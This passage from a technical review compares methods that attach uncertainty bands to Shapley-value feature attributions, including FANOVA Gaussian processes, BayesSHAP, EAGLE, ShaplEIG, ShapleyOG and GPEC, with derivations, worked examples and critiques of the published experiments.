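Mohammadi and colleagues derive the sums from Newton's identities, a recursion with alternating signs, but their software uses the polynomial because the recursion can lose precision. They state that explaining one input takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations with $n$ training points. As written, however, step 2 of their algorithm alone takes that many for each feature, so computing all $d$ attributions takes on the order of $nd^3$. The total is quadratic in $d$ if one limits the size of the interactions, as their experiments do, or computes a single polynomial for all features and divides it by one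 factor at a time.

The timing test used models trained on 500 simulated points and averaged results over 30 explained inputs. The comparison method sums over all sets of features in the same game and computes only the means.

| Features | Recursive method (mean and variance) | Sum over all sets (mean only) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 s | 1.35 s |
| 22 | 0.62 s | over 2,600 s |
| 25 | under a few seconds | unfinished after 5 hours |
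| 100 | a few seconds | not feasible |

The slower method's running time roughly doubles with each added feature. The recursive method was also faster than LIME and a version of GP-SHAP on six real datasets.

To test accuracy, Mohammadi and colleagues simulated datasets with 20 independent Gaussian features, two to four of which affect the outcome, and checked how highly each method ranked those features. Their method came closest to the ideal ranking overall. But the test uses only the mean attributions, so it does not show whether the intervals have the right width. It also penalises correct explanations, because a relevant feature can have a true attribution near zero at a particular input.

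### What exactness costs

The payoffs are exact for a particular game, which is different from the one in GP-SHAP. Summing the components within a coalition is the same as averaging the model over the other features as if all features were independent. GP-SHAP uses the conditional game instead. Suppose the rent model has an additional interaction of $50x_1x_2$ euros. For the flat at $(1,1)$, with a correlation of 0.8, the true function has these attributions:

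| Game | Area | Rooms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, as in GP-SHAP | 165 | 145 | 310 |
| Marginal | 205 | 105 | 310 |
| Sum of components | 225 | 125 | 350 |

Even the totals differ, because the average prediction is 1,040 euros in the real population but 1,000 if area and rooms are independent. As Mohammadi and colleagues say, their game avoids estimating conditional distributions, but it does so by ignoring the dependence between features. Their simulations don't test the effect of this, because the simulated features are independent. The calculation also needs the density of each individual feature. The researchers transform the features to make them approximately Gaussian, which allows closed formulas for the kernel.

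The second drawback is that the method explains only GPs with a FANOVA kernel, so anyone with an ordinary GP must train a new model. Seitz objects that purely additive GPs typically predict complex data poorly, but this applies only to models without interactions. If all $\sigma_q^2$ are 1, the full FANOVA kernel is the product of the terms $1+\tilde k_i$ over all features, and it can represent interactions of any order. The experiments, however, limit interactions to at most five features, which for 20 features keeps 21,699 of about a million components. All pairs also share one scale, so the scales cannot make one pair's interaction more likely than another's.

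Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that this structure does not reduce predictive performance, but their experiments, which compare explanations and feature selection, never compare the FANOVA GP's predictions with an ordinary GP's. Lu and colleagues refer to earlier tests in which the orthogonal additive kernel predicted competitively. These tests make the claim plausible for tabular data, but it is much less certain for images or text.

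### Infinitely wide neural networks

A neural network with random weights becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide. Each unit adds up many independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem its value is approximately Gaussian. The network's architecture determines the kernel, which can be computed layer by layer. The Shapley operator is linear, so the Shapley values of such a network are Gaussian too.

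Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, develops this idea for independent features with finitely many possible values. The model becomes a sum of fixed basis functions $\Psi_k$ with coefficients $\hat h(k)$, and

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k\,:\,k_i\neq0} \frac{\hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x)}{d(k)},$$

where $k_i \neq 0$ means that $\Psi_k$ involves feature $i$, and $d(k)$ is the number of features it involves. Adding up the terms that involve the same features gives the FANOVA components, so this is the same formula as for the additive GP. It applies to any function of such features, including a neural network.

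The main probabilistic result concerns the error from dropping terms. Let $h_N$ be a network of finite width and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the terms that one keeps. If the basis functions are eigenfunctions of the limiting kernel with eigenvalues $s_k$, the expected error in $\phi_i$ is at most

$$c_i\left(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{S}} s_k} + \varepsilon_N\right),$$

where $c_i$ depends on the dropped terms and $\varepsilon_N$ is the Wasserstein distance between the finite network and its GP limit. The first term is the expected size of what one drops from the GP, and the second accounts for the finite width.

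Morales gives no rate at which $\varepsilon_N$ falls with width, so the bound does not show how wide a network must be. The same inequality bounds the difference between the attributions of any two functions by a constant times the distance between the functions, and this constant can be large. For balanced yes-or-no features, it is 4.8 with 10 features and 75 with 20. A network close to its GP limit on average can therefore still have quite different attributions at a particular input.

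The limit also describes random initial weights, before any training, so its distribution over attributions is a prior. Conditioning this GP on data in the usual way gives exact bands for the resulting Bayesian model, but those bands don't automatically apply to a finite network trained by gradient descent.

Morales's experiment leaves this question open because it used a single trained network, which predicts strokes from the records of 4,795 patients. An expansion with interactions of up to three features gave average attributions similar to those of Kernel SHAP, a standard sampling method. Computing the attributions for each age group took 1 to 3 milliseconds with the expansion, not counting the time to build it, and 475 to 623 seconds with Kernel SHAP.

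## Uncertainty from evaluating only some coalitions

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every coalition, or a model whose structure supplies those payoffs, as the FANOVA kernel does. Most models have no such structure, and a single payoff can take a lot of computation. If the players are hyperparameters or parts of a training set, each payoff requires retraining a model. In practice, one evaluates some coalitions and estimates the rest. Because the explained model is fixed, the error bar shows only the uncertainty from this estimation.

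The width of this uncertainty depends on the assumptions about the missing payoffs. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP assume that payoffs scatter around a linear function like noisy measurements. ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG, both from 2026, assume that similar coalitions have similar payoffs, which they model with a GP.

### Linear regression with an error bar

Kernel SHAP, like LIME, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs with some features switched off, and reports the coefficients as the attributions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give this regression a Bayesian form. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a vector of zeros and ones that marks the features switched on, $y$ the model's output, and $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ the weight of this perturbation. Then

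$$y = \boldsymbol\phi^\top\mathbf{z} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(\mathbf{z})}\right), \qquad \boldsymbol\phi \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and $\sigma^2$ has a scaled inverse chi-squared prior with parameters $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. LIME's weights, which fall with distance from the explained input, give BayesLIME. The weights from the regression form of the Shapley operator give BayesSHAP. A fixed model always returns the same output for the same input, so $\varepsilon$ is not measurement noise. It stands for everything that a linear function misses, above all interactions between features.

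With $N$ perturbations as the rows of $Z$ and their weights on the diagonal of $W$, the posterior of $\boldsymbol\phi$ is

$$\boldsymbol\phi \mid \sigma^2, Z, \mathbf{y} \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat{\boldsymbol\phi}, \sigma^2 V), \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\phi} = V Z^\top W \mathbf{y}.$$

The posterior of $\sigma^2$ has the same form as its prior. Its first parameter rises from $n_0$ to $n_0 + N$, and its second becomes the average of $\sigma_0^2$ and $s^2$ with weights $n_0$ and $N$, where

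$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[(\mathbf{y} - Z\hat{\boldsymbol\phi})^\top W (\mathbf{y} - Z\hat{\boldsymbol\phi}) + \hat{\boldsymbol\phi}^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\phi}\right].$$

Slack and colleagues set $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ to $10^{-6}$, which leaves $\sigma^2$ close to $s^2$. Averaging over $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution. With a hundred or more perturbations, its 95 percent interval is roughly $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\,s\sqrt{V_{ii}}$.

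The identity matrix in $V$ comes from the prior on $\boldsymbol\phi$ and pulls the attributions towards zero. This effect is negligible only if the weights are large compared with 1. The usual Shapley weights are small, and if every coalition is evaluated once, the prior would shrink the differences between attributions by more than half. In the rent model, it would change attributions of 200 and 100 euros to 167 and 133. An implementation therefore has to rescale the weights or drop the identity matrix, as Chau and colleagues do when they restate the method.

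Treating the misfit as noise is reasonable when one draws a few hundred coalitions at random out of a billion, because the misfit at each is then random and averaging over many of them reduces its effect on the coefficients. In tests by Slack and colleagues, 95 percent BayesSHAP intervals from 100 perturbations contained the values from 10,000 perturbations 88 to 98 percent of the time.

The assumption fails once the sample includes a large share of all coalitions. Suppose two players earn 1 each alone and 4 together. After evaluating all four coalitions, we know both Shapley values are exactly 2. But the linear fit predicts 2 for each player alone, where the true payoff is 1, so $s^2$ is positive and BayesSHAP still reports an interval. Evaluating the same coalitions again would narrow the interval, although the repeated payoffs contain no new information.

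Slack and colleagues also report the distribution of $\varepsilon$ and use its probability density at zero as a quality score for the explanation. As $N$ grows, the uncertainty about $\boldsymbol\phi$ goes to zero, while $\varepsilon$ settles at the error of the best linear fit. A LIME explanation can have very short bars and still describe the model badly, because the bars show only how precisely the sample determines the best linear fit.

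### Why all features get nearly the same width

Suppose a program switches each feature on with probability one half, independently of the others. A feature is then on in half of the perturbations and a pair of features in a quarter of them, so if $\bar\pi$ is the average weight,

$$Z^\top W Z \approx \frac{N\bar\pi}{4}\left(I + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right), \qquad V \approx \frac{4}{N\bar\pi}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d+1}\right).$$

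All diagonal entries of $V$ are equal, and $\sigma^2$ is the same for all features. Each attribution therefore has a variance of about $4s^2/(N\bar\pi)$, regardless of its feature's role in the model. The Shapley weights preserve this symmetry because they depend only on coalition size. Small differences between the bars come from the random draw.

Chau and colleagues show the effect on a GP for California house prices with eight features. The BayesSHAP bars had the same length for every feature, while the GP-SHAP bars differed. They conclude that BayesSHAP captures overall estimation performance but not feature-specific uncertainty. Equal bars can be correct, however. If all perturbations have the same weight and the regression includes an intercept, the sampling error of every coefficient has about the same variance, $4/N$ times the mean squared misfit, even when some features interact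 strongly and others have no effect.

The formula also shows how many more perturbations one needs for a given precision. After $S$ initial perturbations, a 95 percent interval of $\pm w$ takes about

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(w/1.96)^2} - S$$

further ones, a number that Slack and colleagues call "perturbations-to-go". With $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, 200 perturbations give an interval of ± 0.039, and reaching ± 0.02 takes another 568. They describe $w$ as the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the half-width. On images of handwritten digits, the number varied considerably from one image to the next, so a fixed budget for all explanations wastes evaluations on some and leaves others imprecise.

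### Adding the two variances

A GP with many features has both kinds of uncertainty: the data leave the function uncertain, and nobody can evaluate all its coalitions. BayesGP-SHAP adds the two. With $\ell$ sampled coalitions and a given $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the attributions is

$$A_\ell B_\ell^\top \tilde K_{XX} B_\ell A_\ell^\top + \sigma^2 (Z_\ell^\top W_\ell Z_\ell)^{-1}.$$

The left-hand term is the GP-SHAP covariance, computed from only the sampled coalitions. The right-hand term is the BayesSHAP covariance without the identity matrix, with $\sigma^2$ drawn from its posterior. If the GP contributes a standard deviation of 50 euros and the sampling contributes 30 euros, the total standard deviation is 58 euros. Adding the variances keeps the two sources separate, so a user can see whether more training data or more coalitions would narrow the interval.

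Chau and colleagues estimate $\sigma^2$ from the GP's mean payoffs, which makes the sampling term somewhat too small. The misfit is a sum of squares, so its average over functions drawn from the posterior is at least as large as the misfit of their mean, and individual functions usually have stronger interactions than the mean.

In their house-price example, they trained the GP on either a quarter of the data or all of it, and used either half the coalitions or all of them. Both uncertainties generally fell with more data and more coalitions, and the sampling term fell faster. With all 256 coalitions, no sampling error remains, but the formula still adds a positive variance, as in the two-player example. Plain GP-SHAP is the better choice when there are few features.

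### Choosing perturbations by information gain

So far the perturbations have been random. Slack and colleagues also propose "focused sampling", which favours perturbations whose output the regression predicts least precisely. The predictive variance is approximately $s^2(1 + \mathbf{z}^\top V \mathbf{z})$. By the approximation for $V$, a perturbation with $k$ features switched on has

$$\mathbf{z}^\top V \mathbf{z} \approx \frac{4k}{N\bar\pi}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d+1}\right),$$

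which is largest when about half the features are on. For BayesSHAP this is an unfortunate choice, because these are the coalitions with the smallest Shapley weights.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, make a similar objection for BayesLIME: the predictive variance ignores how far a new perturbation lies from the explained input. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian regression but selects perturbations by expected information gain, the amount by which an evaluation should reduce the entropy of the attributions. For a Gaussian, entropy is half the logarithm of the covariance determinant, plus a constant. A new perturbation changes $V^{-1}$ to $V^{-1} + \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top$, which divides the determinant of $V$ by $1 + \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z}^\top V\mathbf{z}$. The gain is therefore

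$$\tfrac12\log\bigl(1 + \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z}^\top V \mathbf{z}\bigr),$$

and EAGLE evaluates the candidates with the largest $\pi(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z}^\top V\mathbf{z}$. The weight $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ keeps them close to the explained input.

Chugh and colleagues prove that, for perturbations of length at most 1, the sum of these scores over $t$ evaluations cannot exceed $2d\log(1+t/d)$. For ten features the limit is 48 after 100 evaluations and 61 after 200, so later evaluations add much less. They also prove that the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $d$. That proof assumes the explained model is linear with independent noise. This removes the main difficulty, which is that the best linear fit to a nonlinear model depends on where one evaluates the model. EAGLE changes the mix of perturbations without correcting for this, so its attributions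 can converge to different values from LIME's.

Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on six datasets, explaining 50 inputs from each with 500 evaluations per explanation. They measured the reduction in uncertainty by D-efficiency, $(|V_0|/|V_t|)^{1/d}$, where $V_0$ is the matrix before any evaluations and $V_t$ is the matrix after $t$ evaluations. At 500 evaluations, EAGLE's D-efficiency was about 1.5 times that of BayesLIME. EAGLE reached BayesLIME's final value after 310 to 390 evaluations, which is 22 to 38 percent fewer. For the same $\sigma^2$, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to intervals about 18 percent narrower on average. Chugh and colleagues also plotted 90 percent credible intervals for one randomly chosen case each from a credit dataset and a census dataset. EAGLE's intervals were the narrowest for all features, but the paper doesn't give the widths as numbers.

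EAGLE selects perturbations to shrink the determinant of $V$, so its narrower intervals are expected. D-efficiency also rose steadily when Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior, although a stronger prior adds no information about the explained model. Neither result shows that the narrower intervals contain the right values as often as the wider ones.

Agreement between repeated runs is more informative. One measure of it divides the number of top-five features that two runs share by the number that appear in either run. This averaged 0.78 to 0.86 for EAGLE and 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree, did better on COMPAS, and GLIME, which samples closer to the input, did better on ImageNet. But EAGLE always takes the highest-scoring candidates, so different runs evaluate similar perturbations and can agree while sharing the same error.

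Selecting the perturbations also takes time. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 evaluations took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with ordinary LIME. In those 8 seconds, LIME could have evaluated tens of thousands of random perturbations and had a much smaller sampling error. Choosing perturbations carefully is worthwhile only when each evaluation of the model is slow or expensive.

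### A Gaussian process over coalitions

Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, design their method for such expensive payoffs. They fit a GP to the game itself, with coalitions as inputs and payoffs as outputs. The covariance between two payoffs comes from the Hamming kernel, which in the notation of *ShapleyOG* is

$$k(S, S') = \sigma_\nu^2 \prod_{j \text{ in exactly one of } S, S'} \beta_j, \qquad 0 < \beta_j < 1.$$

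Each player who is in only one of the two coalitions reduces the covariance by a multiplicative mismatch factor $\beta_j$. If a player hardly affects the payoffs, $\beta_j$ is close to 1, and coalitions with and without that player are almost interchangeable. The method learns these factors from the payoffs.

Interactions are part of this model, and the mismatch factors determine how strong it expects them to be. If we code membership as +1 and absence as −1, the game splits into a constant, single-player effects and interactions. The effect that involves exactly the players in $T$ has a prior share of the variance equal to

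$$\prod_{j\in T}\frac{1-\beta_j}{2}\,\prod_{j\notin T}\frac{1+\beta_j}{2}.$$

With ten players and all factors equal to 0.5, interactions account for 76 percent of the variance and single-player effects for 19 percent. With factors of 0.9, the interaction share falls to 9 percent and the single-player share rises to 32 percent. The constant accounts for the rest in both cases. Because each player has only one factor, the prior cannot describe a player who has a large effect alone but never interacts with others.

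Given the data $D$, the payoffs of all coalitions have a joint Gaussian distribution with some mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the Shapley operator gives

$$\boldsymbol\phi \mid D \sim \mathcal{N}(A\boldsymbol\mu,\; A\Sigma A^\top).$$

This is the same calculation as in GP-SHAP, but here a payoff is random only until someone evaluates it. The evaluations have no noise, so the variance falls to zero once all coalitions have been evaluated.

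### Two players, one evaluation at a time

Take two players, $\sigma_\nu^2 = 1$ and both mismatch factors equal to 0.5. With the payoffs in the order $\varnothing, \{1\}, \{2\}, \{1,2\}$, their prior covariance is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.25 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 1's Shapley value is half of $-\nu(\varnothing) + \nu(1) - \nu(2) + \nu(12)$. Its prior variance is a quarter of the sum of all entries of $K$, each multiplied by the coefficients ($1$ or $-1$) of its two coalitions. That sum is 3, so the variance is 0.75.

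Evaluating the empty and the full coalition determines $\nu(12) - \nu(\varnothing)$, the sum of the two Shapley values. How this sum is divided remains uncertain because it depends on $\nu(1) - \nu(2)$. This difference has variance $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ and is uncorrelated with both known payoffs. Each player's Shapley value changes by half of any change in this difference, so its remaining variance is $1.5/4 = 0.375$.

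Suppose we then evaluate player 1 alone. Only $\nu(2)$ is missing, and the GP predicts it as

$$\tfrac12\nu(\varnothing) + \tfrac12\nu(12) - \tfrac14\nu(1),$$

with variance 0.5625. A quarter of this, 0.141, is left in the Shapley value. The last evaluation removes it.

| Known payoffs | Variance of one Shapley value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | ± 1.70 |
| $\varnothing$ and $\{1,2\}$ | 0.375 | ± 1.20 |
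| $\varnothing$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1\}$ | 0.141 | ± 0.74 |
| All four | 0 | ± 0 |

In the rent model, suppose we measure payoffs from the average rent, use a prior standard deviation of 100 euros, and know that area and rooms together are worth 300 euros and rooms alone 100. The GP predicts 125 euros for area alone, so the attribution for area is $\tfrac12(125 + 300 - 100) = 162.5$ euros, with an interval of ± 73.5. The true attribution is 200 euros, one standard deviation away. A linear regression would have given exactly 200, because the rent model has no interactions. The GP doesn't assume this, so its interval allows for interactions.

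### Which coalition to evaluate next

ShaplEIG selects coalitions by expected information gain about all the Shapley values together. Since everything is Gaussian, the gain from a candidate $S$ has a closed form:

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\mathbb{V}[\nu(S)]}{\mathbb{V}[\nu(S)] - Q(S)}, \qquad Q(S) = \mathbf{c}^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{c},$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ holds the covariances between the candidate's payoff and the Shapley values. $Q(S)$ is the part of the payoff's variance that the Shapley values would explain. The best candidate is thus the coalition whose payoff is most strongly correlated with the Shapley values, which need not be the one with the most uncertain payoff.

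Rundel and colleagues illustrate the rule with three players. Players 1 and 2 contribute 1 each and a further 1 when both are present, while player 3 contributes 0.01. The payoffs of the empty coalition, the full coalition and the three single players are known, so only the three pairs remain to be evaluated. The fitted kernel gives player 3 a mismatch factor of about 0.94 and the others about 0.21. The pair $\{1,2\}$ then has the highest covariance with the remaining pairs and the largest information gain. Evaluating it reveals the interaction and reduces the mean squared error of the Shapley values from 0.024 to about 0.000005. Evaluating one of the other pairs instead reduces it only to about 0.0009. A method that selects coalitions by size alone picks $\{1,2\}$ one time in three. When all three players are interchangeable, the three pairs have equal gains and the rule has no advantage.

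For fixed mismatch factors, the gain depends only on which coalitions one has evaluated, as with the width of any GP's error bars. ShaplEIG responds to the observed payoffs only because it refits the factors:

1. Evaluate $p+1$ initial coalitions of the $p$ players.
2. Fit the mismatch factors to all payoffs so far.
3. Compute the information gain for all remaining coalitions, or for up to 1,024 candidates in larger games.
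4. Evaluate the best candidate and return to step 2, up to a total of 512 evaluations in the experiments.

At the start, this means fitting $p$ mismatch factors to $p+1$ payoffs, so the prior on these factors strongly influences the early bands. The posterior also treats the fitted factors as exact. Rundel and colleagues mainly use the covariance to select coalitions, and their main experiments measure the error of the estimated Shapley values rather than the coverage of the intervals. By that measure, the method did well on small budgets.

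Computing the gain directly would require the covariance of all $2^p$ payoffs. Rundel and colleagues avoid this by using the kind of polynomial that makes Shapley values fast to compute for FANOVA GPs. Because the Hamming kernel is a product over players and the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, they can sum the kernel values for all pairs of coalitions of given sizes without listing the pairs. Computing the gain after $t$ evaluations takes on the order of $p^4 + t^3$ operations.

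Refitting the factors takes much longer than computing the gains. With up to 16 players, refitting took up to 2 minutes per evaluation, while computing the gains took less than a second. With about 100 players, refitting took up to 25 minutes and computing the gains up to 30 seconds. The refitting time is acceptable if each payoff requires training a large model, but not if it requires only a single prediction.

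### Using only half of the game

*ShapleyOG* reduces this computing time in several ways, one of which is to discard the part of the game that cannot affect the Shapley values. Write $\bar S$ for the complement of $S$, the players outside it. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part,

$$\nu_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl(\nu(S) - \nu(\bar S)\bigr), \qquad \nu_{\text{even}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl(\nu(S) + \nu(\bar S)\bigr),$$

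and the Shapley values of the even part are all zero. To see why, compare what player $i$ adds to $S$ with what $i$ adds to the players outside $S \cup \{i\}$. The Shapley formula gives both contributions the same weight. In an even game a coalition earns as much as its complement, so the second contribution is the first with its sign reversed, and they cancel.

In the two-player game, the odd part consists of two numbers, $a = \tfrac12(\nu(12) - \nu(\varnothing))$ and $b = \tfrac12(\nu(1) - \nu(2))$, and the Shapley values are $a+b$ and $a-b$. Under the prior, $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 0.375 each. The table shows steps because the pair $\varnothing$ and $\{1,2\}$ determines $a$ and removes half of the variance, and the pair $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ determines $b$ and removes the rest. The intermediate value of 0.141 appears because the GP can partly predict $b$ from the value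 of one coalition in its pair.

ShapleyOG therefore always evaluates a coalition together with its complement and fits a GP to the odd part only, with kernel $\tfrac12\bigl(k(S,S') - k(S,\bar S')\bigr)$. For fixed mismatch factors, *ShapleyOG* proves that the distribution of the Shapley values and the choice of the next pair are exactly the same as with the full GP. This holds because the odd and even parts are independent under the Hamming kernel. The GP has half as many data points, and the computation for the central matrix factorisation grows with the cube of that number, so it falls by a factor of up to eight.

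In larger games, the biggest saving comes from refitting the mismatch factors only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Between refits, the algorithm updates the information gains instead of recomputing them. It also replaces the polynomial calculation of the prior covariance by a numerical integral. For one Shapley value,

$$\mathbb{V}[\phi_i] = 2\sigma_\nu^2(1-\beta_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \prod_{r\ne i}\bigl(1 - (1-\beta_r)(u + w - 2uw)\bigr)\,du\,dw.$$

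In the two-player example, the integral is 0.75 and the factor in front of it is 1, so the prior variance is again 0.75. The integrand is a polynomial, so a weighted sum over about $p/2$ points in each direction gives the integral exactly, and a computer can evaluate the points in parallel.

For a 101-player game based on crime data, these changes reduced the computing time for 2,048 evaluations from 18 hours to less than a minute, excluding the time to compute the payoffs. Across 15 games, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average. With 111 players, the overhead stayed below a minute for 1,024 evaluations, but rose to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations in the larger games.

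Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each payoff takes to compute. When each took 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP, a simpler method that fits a polynomial to the odd part and does not adapt its choice of coalitions, reached a given accuracy sooner. When each took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower error for the same total time; 0.1 seconds is roughly one run of a large model. In a game with 1,024 players, using 8 integration points in each direction instead of more than 500 gave the same covariances to machine precision and reduced the time for that part of the calculation from 12 minutes to 14 seconds. The polynomial method from ShaplEIG did not finish that part once in 24 hours.

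## Gaussian processes fitted to explanations

ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG fit a GP to the payoffs behind a single explanation. Another approach is to explain many inputs, treat each attribution as an observation of an unknown function from inputs to attributions, and fit a GP to those observations. The GP then gives a mean and a standard deviation for the attributions at any other input. This fit does not use the labels from the model's training set, so it is not obvious what the standard deviation measures.

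*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) uses a Gaussian process fitted to explanations to flag those that may be unreliable. Chau and colleagues use one to predict explanations without computing them.

### A latent function behind the explanations

Hill and colleagues consider a classifier that diagnoses patients from their cholesterol level and sodium intake. Two patients with similar values receive the same prediction, but the decision boundary, the line that separates the two classes, is so jagged near them that a different feature matters most for each. A doctor who applied one patient's explanation to the other would be wrong, and could not tell this from error bars for the sampling of coalitions.

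Their method, GPEC, explains $N$ inputs $X_1,\dots,X_N$ with any attribution method and models the attribution of feature $d$ as

$$E_{n,d} = h_d(X_n) + \eta_{n,d}, \qquad h_d \sim \mathcal{GP}(0,k), \qquad \eta_{n,d} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{n,d}^2).$$

The function $h_d$ is the latent explanation, and $\eta_{n,d}$ is the error of the explainer. A method like BayesSHAP supplies the variance $\sigma_{n,d}^2$ itself. For other random methods, one repeats the explanation several times and takes the variance of the results, and for a deterministic method one sets the noise to zero. At a new input $x^*$, the reported uncertainty is the GP's posterior variance,

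$$\mathbb{V}_d(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k(x^*,X)\,(K_{XX}+\Sigma_d)^{-1}\,k(X,x^*),$$

where $\Sigma_d$ is the diagonal matrix of the noise variances.

As in any GP with fixed settings, this variance does not depend on the values the GP is fitted to, here the attributions. It depends on the feature $d$ only through that feature's noise, so with a deterministic explainer every feature gets a band of the same width, including features the classifier ignores.

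### Distance along the decision boundary

The new part of GPEC is the kernel. Hill and colleagues want it to assign low similarity even to two inputs that are close together if the decision boundary near them is complicated, because one input's explanation then reveals little about the other's.

The classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its output is exactly ½. The geodesic distance $d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')$ between two boundary points $m$ and $m'$ is measured along the boundary, so it equals the straight-line distance if the boundary is flat and exceeds it if the boundary winds. The similarity of the two points is $\exp(-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m,m'))$. On curved boundaries, this is a valid kernel only for some values of $\lambda$, which one has to find by trial.

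Most inputs do not lie on the boundary, so each input $x$ gets a weighted set of boundary points, with weights $q(m \mid x)$ proportional to $\exp(-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2)$ times the density from which the boundary points come. The weighted exponential geodesic (WEG) kernel is the average similarity over both sets:

$$k(x,x') = \iint e^{-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')}\; q(m \mid x)\, q(m' \mid x')\; dm\, dm'.$$

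A large $\rho$ concentrates the weight on the nearest boundary points, and a small $\rho$ spreads it out.

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and let $\rho$ be so large that only the nearest boundary point counts. Suppose the nearest boundary points of two inputs are 0.2 apart, and we have a noise-free explanation of one input. If the boundary is flat, the similarity is $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$, and the other input's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.57. If the boundary curves so that the path along it between the same two points has length 1, the similarity drops to 0.37 and the standard deviation rises to 0.93, close to the prior value of 1.

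In practice, the software samples points on the boundary. For neural networks, it pairs inputs with slightly altered copies that the network classifies differently, then searches the line between each pair for the point where the class changes. It links the sampled points into a graph and uses the shortest path lengths as geodesic distances. It needs to compute these distances only once per classifier.

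### What the theorem proves

Hill and colleagues state a theorem that connects the kernel to the complexity of the boundary. According to the theorem, if a boundary is made of flat pieces, bending one piece and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the similarity of every pair of inputs.

The proof has three steps:

1. Distances within a flat piece are as short as possible, so bending it lengthens them.
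2. The average of $e^{-\lambda d_{\text{geo}}}$ over all pairs of boundary points therefore falls. This proves the claim for $\rho = 0$, where the weights no longer depend on the inputs.
3. The kernel changes continuously with $\rho$, so the claim also holds for all $\rho$ below some positive threshold.

The theorem as stated has no such threshold, but its proof covers only values of $\rho$ near 0. At $\rho=0$ the kernel is useless because it has the same value for every pair of inputs, which would make the latent explanation constant.

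For large $\rho$ the claim can fail. For example, if the boundary is the horizontal axis, the inputs $(-1,5)$ and $(1,5)$ have nearest boundary points that are 2 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.14 for $\lambda=1$. If the boundary instead rises in a narrow hump to a height of 5 between the inputs, both nearest boundary points are close to the top of the hump and to each other. The similarity goes up even though the boundary has become more complex.

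A lower similarity also does not guarantee a wider band. The kernel also determines the prior variance $k(x^*,x^*)$, which by the theorem falls too. If all kernel values fell by half and there were no noise, the posterior variance would fall by half. Dividing each $k(x,x')$ by $\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(x',x')}$ keeps the prior variance from falling. Hill and colleagues offer this as an option, but neither their theorem nor their printed algorithm uses it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the bands widen near complicated boundaries.

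### How the noise enters

BayesGP-SHAP adds its two variances, whereas GPEC puts the explainer's noise inside the matrix inverse, so the effect of the noise depends on the boundary. In the example with two inputs, suppose the known explanation has a noise variance of 0.25. With the flat boundary, the variance at the other input rises from 0.33 to 0.46. With the detour, it rises only from 0.86 to 0.89, because the known explanation provides little information about the other input, so its noise has little effect there.

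Hill and colleagues separate the two parts of the uncertainty by fitting GPEC with and without noise and subtracting. They did this for BayesSHAP and an older sampling method, Shapley Sampling Values. The difference was larger for BayesSHAP, and they suggest that users may prefer Shapley Sampling Values in such a case. But the two noise variances are not directly comparable, because BayesSHAP's comes from the misfit of a linear regression and that of Shapley Sampling Values comes from repeated runs. When they cut the number of samples per explanation from 200 to 5, the total uncertainty rose at most of the plotted points and fell at none.

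The formula leaves out the noise in the explanation of $x^*$ itself. This is fine if the GP's mean is the reported attribution. In the paper's image examples, however, the intervals combine the BayesLIME attribution with the GPEC uncertainty, so for a new image they omit the sampling error of the BayesLIME attribution.

### Experiments with GPEC

The first tests used two features at a time so that the uncertainty could be plotted as a heatmap. In a synthetic example, the boundary oscillates faster as the first feature approaches zero. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest where that feature was between −4 and 4, the region with the strongest oscillations. Uncertainty was nearly uniform for BayesSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain, which trains a second network to produce explanations and resamples its training data. For a GP with a squared exponential kernel, uncertainty depended only on the distance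 from the explained inputs.

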